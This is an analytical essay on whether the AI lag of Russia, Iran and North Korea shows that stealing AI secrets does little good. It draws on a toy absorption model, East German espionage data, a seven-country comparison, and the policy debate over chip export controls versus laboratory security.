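- **Iran's start-ups** boomed in the 2010s, when sanctions kept foreign rivals out and Iranians built local versions of Amazon and Uber. Members of the elite then took over the successful businesses, and many entrepreneurs gave up.

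Volozh's Dutch company sold Yandex's Russian business in 2024, and Moscow required foreign owners like it to accept at most half the market value. That rule gives entrepreneurs a reason not to start a similar company in Moscow.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. VK's shares could have fallen because of the war or poor management. Kiselev himself praises the online shops Wildberries and Ozon, which grew very large under the same courts. However, a dispute over Wildberries' merger with a much smaller company led to a fatal shooting at Wildberries' Moscow office in 2024.

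His argument also explains why Russia has no OpenAI better than it explains why GigaChat is limited. Sber, the state-controlled bank that makes GigaChat, doesn't have to fear that someone close to the state will seize it. It is still a year behind, despite a large budget and a chief executive who has talked about AI for a decade.

Gref partly agreed with Graham. At the same forum, before the far harsher sanctions of 2022, he said that sanctions hindered investment in Russia less than the investment climate did, and he called for a serious system of institutions and investor rights (TASS, 2016). But RBTH's *SPIEF 2016* (2016) reports that he also thought innovation would bring growth under any political model. The two statements are compatible if investors can have secure rights without democracy, which is roughly the question that China's case raises.

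### The Chinese objection

China is a counterexample to Kiselev's claim that countries where a small circle holds all the power are "destined for technological stagnation". It has one ruling party, and its courts answer to that party, but its best models trail American ones by months.

The Chinese government has also intervened against its entrepreneurs. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, also attended the 2016 forum in St Petersburg. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the stock-market debut of his financial company Ant, days after he criticised them in public, and the next year they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. Alibaba survived and now makes the Qwen models that Russian banks and drone developers depend on.

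Secure property rights are not enough to reach the frontier either. Britain, Canada and Japan have independent courts and many good AI researchers, but none has a domestically owned company with a frontier model. Google bought Britain's best candidate, DeepMind, in 2014.

A weaker version of Kiselev's argument is still defensible. Chinese founders may have no protection against the party, but most can expect to get rich if they stay out of politics. Z.ai and MiniMax each raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, at least 16 times what all Russian AI companies together raised from venture investors in 2024. Kiselev's one figure for China also fits this weaker version. In 2020, the Chinese stock market was worth 80% of GDP, compared with 45% in Russia and 195% in the United States.

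China's other great advantage is size. It has almost ten times Russia's population, so its companies can recover the cost of a model from a large home market. The ifeng commentary puts the number of Russian speakers at about 200 million. China also has several strong developers competing with each other, whereas Russia has two, and the Chinese government can afford to back many at once. In April 2025 the Chinese government announced $8.5 billion for young AI companies, about 20 times what Russia's draft budget gives its main AI programme over three years.

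China's size also limits the damage from policies that hurt smaller countries. Samuel Bendett thinks Russia is "shooting themselves in the foot" by restricting Telegram, VPNs and foreign applications, because its technology sector is too small to do without them. China has blocked far more of the internet for much longer, but it has enough programmers and users to support domestic alternatives. A new Russian AI law puts domestic models under state control, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* (2026). China has required public chatbots to follow the party line since 2023, but its developers have kept up.

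Brain drain also does less damage in a big country. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth, 47% had earned their first degree in China but only 28% worked there. China was losing a large share of its best researchers but still had more of them than any country except the United States. Many who stay never needed foreign training, and a 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China.

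China has all these advantages at once, so a comparison with it cannot show which of them matters most. China has also faced milder sanctions. Its companies could legally buy slightly weakened Nvidia chips for years after Russia lost access altogether, and they can still rent computing power abroad.

In 2021, before America restricted AI chip sales to China or Russia, a Chinese hedge fund called High-Flyer built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, more than twice as many as the five big supercomputers at Yandex and Sber had between them. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, later used the cluster to start DeepSeek. Sanctions don't explain the gap in chips. Both Russian companies could have ordered more, and Sber was far richer than High-Flyer.

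Liang's purchase was unusual even in China, and few people anywhere expected language models to need so many chips. But such a bet was less likely in Russia because of weaknesses its government already knew about. According to Buksha, a study the government commissioned in 2021 found a shortage of key staff, too little venture capital, few sales abroad, and a poor record of turning ideas into products.

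## What three cases can prove about espionage and AI progress

Russia, Iran and North Korea would probably be behind in AI even with stolen secrets, because they are so short of chips and experienced staff. Nobody has shown that they stole anything valuable, that they are not hiding the results, or that they did not lose the benefit to sanctions or war. Their lag is evidence about whether theft helps AI progress only if all three are true.

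### Whether they stole anything worth having

The public record contains no case of Russia, Iran or North Korea stealing frontier AI secrets. If they stole none, their lag can't show whether such theft would have helped them.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, reports that states are trying to get American AI technology by recruiting insiders and by getting people hired for remote jobs under stolen identities. Some of these workers rely on "laptop farms", where an accomplice keeps the employer's computers running so that the worker seems to be in the United States. But a job at an AI company only gives someone the opportunity to steal. The agenda's example of a completed theft is Linwei Ding's, which benefited China.

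A defender of the inference can answer that if capable intelligence services left frontier AI alone, they probably didn't expect much from it. The SVR got into Microsoft, and TraderTraitor has robbed exchanges that guard billions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, so a determined service would have had a fair chance. If none made a serious attempt, perhaps their governments knew that their own laboratories could not use what was stolen. All three states could also download near-frontier open-weight models, which is fairly close to having stolen a frontier model.

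The argument that Russia, Iran and North Korea may not have bothered to steal AI secrets is somewhat persuasive, but it applies only to these three states. A Russian decision not to bother would depend on how much Moscow values a secret, and Beijing may value the same secret differently. The decision might also have been a mistake, because spies who don't understand AI research may not notice that a training method is worth stealing.

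### Whether a success could be secret

AI thefts can stay hidden for a long time, since victims may not disclose them and thieves have even more reason to keep them secret. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), OpenAI told its staff and board about the intrusion into its messaging system but not the public, who learned of it only through press reports the following year.

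How much a state could hide depends on what it did with the stolen secret. It could run a copy of an American model on a few dozen chips inside an intelligence agency without attracting attention, and no public evidence rules out that this is happening. A large training run is harder to conceal because it needs a huge building, hundreds of megawatts of power and more chips than Russia is known to have.

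Epoch AI keeps a list of models that took more than 10^23 operations to train. In August 2026 the list covered 20 countries and territories, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025). It included Russia, Ukraine and Bulgaria, but not Iran or North Korea. Epoch AI warns that it may have missed secretive models, and models near this threshold would be easy to miss. A hundred H100s running at 40% of full speed would perform 10^23 operations in about a month, whereas a training run like Grok 4's takes 5,000 times as many operations.

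Iran or North Korea may therefore have a hidden model of modest size, and any of the three states may have a hidden copy of someone else's model. It is very unlikely that any of them has secretly built a frontier model of its own. This supports the claim that theft has not put these states at the frontier, but it does not show that theft has done nothing for their spies.

### Sanctions and war

All three states are under heavy sanctions, and Russia and Iran have been at war. Either could explain the lag without a theory about espionage. Timing doesn't separate the causes for Russia, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nine months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the first bans on chip sales. Almost the whole race to build large language models has taken place while Russia was at war. Iran was already far behind when it unveiled its platform in March 2025, almost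 a year before the American and Israeli strikes of 2026, so those strikes can't explain why it was behind then, but the decades of sanctions before it could.

Some rich countries that face no sanctions also lack frontier models. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that American and Chinese companies built virtually all the top-ranked models. The United Arab Emirates and Japan have no frontier model, although together they account for nearly two-thirds of the money that governments have publicly committed to national AI projects.

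A South Korean model allows a more exact comparison. SK Telecom, which had legal access to the best chips and bought its own from Nvidia, led the development of A.X K1, a national model with 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active at a time. It trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens, using between 1,024 and 1,536 H200s for 73 days. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the training took about 2×10^24 operations, less than half of what Sber, a sanctioned Russian bank, planned for GigaChat 4.

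Most countries lack a frontier model for reasons unrelated to sanctions, so removing sanctions would probably not be enough to put Russia at the frontier. It could still make a large difference, because Russia has more mathematicians and a bigger domestic technology industry than most countries.

Russia's case offers some evidence on whether theft can make up for having hardly any chips, regardless of whether sanctions, poverty or bad planning caused the shortage. It doesn't show how much theft helps a state with a million chips.

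### How theft and home capability multiply

A toy model shows why. Suppose that the benefit of a stolen secret depends on two things:

months saved = share absorbed × months the secret is worth

The share absorbed is the fraction of the secret's benefit, from zero to one, that the thief can obtain with its chips, engineers and data. The months the secret is worth are the time a fully equipped thief would have needed to discover it without stealing it.

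| Share absorbed | Months saved by a secret worth 12 months | Months saved by a secret worth 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 10.8 | 21.6 |

If Russia can capture none of a stolen secret's value, it saves no time whether the secret is worth a month or ten years, so its failure to catch up is not evidence of how much the secret is worth. Its failure would be nearly as uninformative if it could capture 5%. A secret worth a year would then save Russia 0.6 months, and nobody could detect so small a saving when estimates of its distance from the American frontier range from nine months to several years.

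China may get half the benefit of a stolen secret, in which case a secret that could save a year would save it six months. China could therefore gain a lot from espionage even if Russia gained nothing. The usual explanation of Russia's failure is that it lacks the AI ecosystem to use stolen secrets. This implies that a country with a big ecosystem could use them, and so predicts a large Chinese gain if the secrets are valuable.

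The model leaves out that a very capable state may already know what it steals. If the secret's worth falls steadily from 12 months to zero as the thief's capability rises, the saving becomes share × 12 × (1 − share) months. That is zero for a state that can absorb nothing, three months at a share of one half, and zero again for a state that has already made every discovery itself. Theft would then help a country most when it is good enough to use foreign methods but far enough behind to need them, which is a fair description of China's position in AI.

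Time matters as well, because a secret loses value while the thief is learning to use it. In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, written soon after DeepSeek's breakthrough, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that a stronger Chinese industry mainly means China would adapt stolen models faster. He already expected China to steal the leading American models and methods if very powerful AI arrived soon. DeepSeek's models therefore changed his view of the gap less than they changed the views of many others, who concluded that China was closer to the United States than they had thought.

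Suppose a stolen secret is worth 12 months of progress. A country that needs ten months to put it to use gains two months, while a country that needs three gains nine, so DeepSeek's engineers would make theft more valuable to China. Greenblatt partly accepts the opposing view, that good engineers make theft unnecessary, since he thinks China's progress makes American security measures look somewhat less attractive. He also expects the United States to steal from Chinese companies if they ever take the lead and keep their models closed.

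These are forecasts, and the essay has no data on how long adaptation takes. Greenblatt adds that AI models will speed up adaptation. If so, a stolen model could help a weak state learn to use it, and Russia's record up to 2026 would be a poor guide to how much Russia could gain from theft later.

### What East Germany's spies achieved

The best evidence that theft works this way is the finding that East Germany's spies helped most in industries already close to the West German level. That finding draws on the database of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall and lists 189,725 pieces of information that informants sent between 1970 and 1989. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used each item's keywords to assign it to one or more of 16 industries. They then checked whether industries that received more information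 caught up with their West German counterparts in productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) over the next three years.

This design avoids much of the difficulty of drawing conclusions from Russia, Iran and North Korea. East Germany was also under a Western embargo, but all 16 industries had the same government and the same spies, so differences between the industries are much easier to trace to the stolen information.

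Glitz and Meyersson divided the observations into four groups by how far behind East Germany was. For the same amount of information relative to an industry's output, the estimated effects were:

| Starting distance from West Germany | Estimated narrowing of the gap (log points) |
|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.388 |
| Second smallest | 0.128 |
| Second largest | 0.065 |
| Largest | 0.032 (not distinguishable from zero) |

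The effect in the top row is about twelve times that in the bottom row. Earlier work on ordinary research spending found the opposite pattern, with larger returns in industries further behind. Industries seem to need more existing capability to benefit from stolen information than from ordinary research spending.

Glitz and Meyersson tested whether the spies had concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. They looked at productive informants who stopped reporting, such as those who retired or lost their jobs. Using only the changes in the flow of information that these departures caused, they found a larger effect, though the difference from the main estimate was not statistically significant. They also repeated the analysis with 18 other developed countries in East Germany's place. Those countries received none of the information, and it had no clear connection with their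 productivity.

East Germany was still far behind West Germany in 1989, with an average productivity gap of 189%. The 2017 paper estimates that the gap would have been only 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. The journal version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), estimates a larger effect, finding that East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower without espionage. In electronics, the 2017 paper estimates a gap of 416% with espionage and 562% without it.

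An East German computer factory in 1989 would have been worse without espionage, but a visitor could not have seen how much worse and could easily have concluded that the spying was useless. People who infer from GigaChat's scores that theft doesn't help make the same mistake.

The electronics figure seems to conflict with the finding that espionage did little for the most backward industries. East Germany stole an especially large amount of electronics material, so volume may have made up for the industry's limited ability to use it. However, quantity was usually a bad guide to value. The service graded many of the items, and the 2.8% of those it rated "very valuable" had by far the largest effect. Iran's 31.5 terabytes of academic papers might therefore be worth less than a single very valuable document from a laboratory.

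Industries that received more stolen information filed fewer patents afterwards. A country that relies on theft may therefore weaken the research it will need to use stolen information in the future.

The pattern seen in East German factories probably holds in AI too, but nobody has the data to show it. A method for making chemicals in 1975 might have stayed useful for a decade, whereas an AI method can be public or obsolete within months. That would make the ability to absorb secrets quickly more important in AI.

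### Seven countries compared

Adding the United States, China, South Korea and France gives a slightly better comparison. The table sorts all seven countries by their record of technology theft and the size of their AI ecosystems. It also shows how many notable AI models each country produced in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

| | Large AI ecosystem | Small AI ecosystem |
|---|---|---|
| Strong record or reputation for technology theft | China (30) | France (1), Russia, Iran, North Korea (not listed) |
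| No comparable record | United States (50) | South Korea (5) |

Robert Gates, a former American defence secretary and CIA director, ranked the French next to the Chinese in ability to steal American technology. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Russian and Chinese Assertiveness Poses New Foreign Policy Challenges*, a 2014 interview, he said that French intelligence had for years broken into Paris hotel rooms to copy businessmen's laptops. Grigsby's *Shouting at Americans* reports that the former head of French signals intelligence has confirmed that France was behind the hacking group Animal Farm. This establishes that France is skilled at hacking, but its reputation for industrial espionage rests more on claims like Gates's, which come from officials of a competing country.

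The American entry can also be disputed. Gates said the United States was nearly alone in not using its spies to give its companies an advantage. But American agencies collect foreign technology for national security, and in the late 18th and early 19th centuries American industrial spies toured Britain looking for machines and workers who could run them. South Korea's government has no comparable reputation, though the Korean company Kolon pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to steal DuPont's secrets for making Kevlar, the fibre in bulletproof vests.

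The model counts are rough. Epoch AI's researchers choose the models by hand for technical advances, historical significance or heavy citation, and Stanford HAI warns that the result is not a census. Stanford's chart shows only selected countries, so the absence of Russia, Iran and North Korea doesn't mean they had none. Small counts also fluctuate. *Number of notable AI models by select geographic areas, 2024* (Bett, 2025) lists three for France, and the country's drop to one doesn't mean that French AI shrank by two-thirds. LG alone made four of South Korea's five models.

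Still, both countries with large ecosystems build models at or near the frontier, and none of the other five does, whatever its record of theft. Four countries with a reputation for stealing have not reached the frontier, which refutes the claim that skilled theft is enough by itself to get a country there. But a large ecosystem is partly a result of success, because money and chips flow to countries whose companies already make good models.

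The table is much worse at showing how much theft helps. Showing that would take two countries with similar ecosystems, only one of which steals. The United States and China are not such a pair, because the United States has several times the compute and usually makes the discoveries that others copy. Of the seven countries, only China has started behind and come near the frontier, and it has a strong record of theft. A country that had caught up without copying would make the comparison far more informative, and South Korea may become one. So far, three of the table's four boxes contain only one country each.

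Some invented probabilities illustrate how strong the evidence from the three original cases is. If stolen secrets were enough to put any state at the frontier, there might still be a 30% chance of seeing no frontier model in Russia, Iran or North Korea, because they may not have tried or may be hiding one. If theft helps only well-equipped states, the chance is perhaps 98%. Seeing no frontier model is then about three times as likely under the second theory, so it is decent evidence against the first.

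The chance that Russia, Iran and North Korea would all lack a frontier model is about 98% whether theft saves China a year or no time at all. Their lack of one therefore gives no reason to favor either theory, and adding a fourth or fifth sanctioned country with few chips would not help decide between them.

### Chip controls or laboratory security

American policymakers disagree about whether to put more effort into keeping advanced chips from China or protecting American models from Chinese spying and copying.

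Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, belongs to the first camp. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) quotes him as calling China's lack of advanced chips "the central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI". There is evidence of a shortage. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that Z.ai limited new sign-ups for its coding service to 20% of their earlier daily level because its servers could not cope.

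Washington has been moving in this direction. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department banned Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Reuters, 2026) reports that lawmakers are pressing for at least four further bills, including one that would require companies to track advanced chips.

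Smuggling is the obvious weakness of chip controls. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. On 3 December, senators asked Nvidia's chief executive how many of the company's chips had been diverted to China. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) discusses what remains unanswered.

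People who put security first argue that theft can undo the chip controls. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese developers could steal an unreleased American model and distil it into smaller ones that need fewer chips. It recommends that intelligence agencies warn laboratories about attacks and that the government help protect them. Just Security similarly opposes distillation through fraudulent accounts and proposes gradually escalating sanctions. Wildeford and his co-author Theo Bearman also propose that AI companies check the identity of large customers. They add that copying may lead Americans to overestimate China, as they overestimated the number of Soviet missiles during the Cold War.

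Restricting access to models also has drawbacks. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to its two most capable models, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The next day Z.ai released a new open-weight model and advertised that anyone could download it, wherever they lived.

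Some people want both kinds of protection. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that adversaries will get around any single control, and suggests combining limits on training compute with checks on who uses models and cloud services. Greenblatt wants better security but expects it to fail for a while, so he considers export controls particularly important. He would apply them to the chips that run models as well as those that train them, since someone who steals a model can run it without having to train it. Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), published in a Chinese state newspaper, cites a CNBC report that tighter chip restrictions and limits on distillation could together widen America's lead through 2027.

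Supporters of chip controls and supporters of stronger security can both cite Russia. The first group can say that Russia's spies achieved nothing in AI because Russia had no chips. The second can reply that China does have chips, so secrets are worth much more there and need better protection. Both arguments are consistent with the toy model, in which security reduces the value of what a thief obtains and chip controls reduce the share of it that the thief can absorb.

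If a secret is worth 12 months and China's share is one half, stealing it saves China six months. Halving the share cuts the saving to three months, and so does halving the value of what China steals. Doing both cuts it to one and a half months, so whichever policy comes second achieves less than it would have alone. The better choice depends on how much each policy would change in China and what it would cost. Those numbers can't be estimated from Russia's case, because at a share near zero neither policy makes a visible difference.

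Chip controls also slow China's own research, even if China steals nothing. Security at AI labs protects against thieves who could not build a frontier model themselves. A North Korean hacking unit, for example, could run stolen weights on a few dozen chips, and export controls are unlikely to stop it from getting that many.
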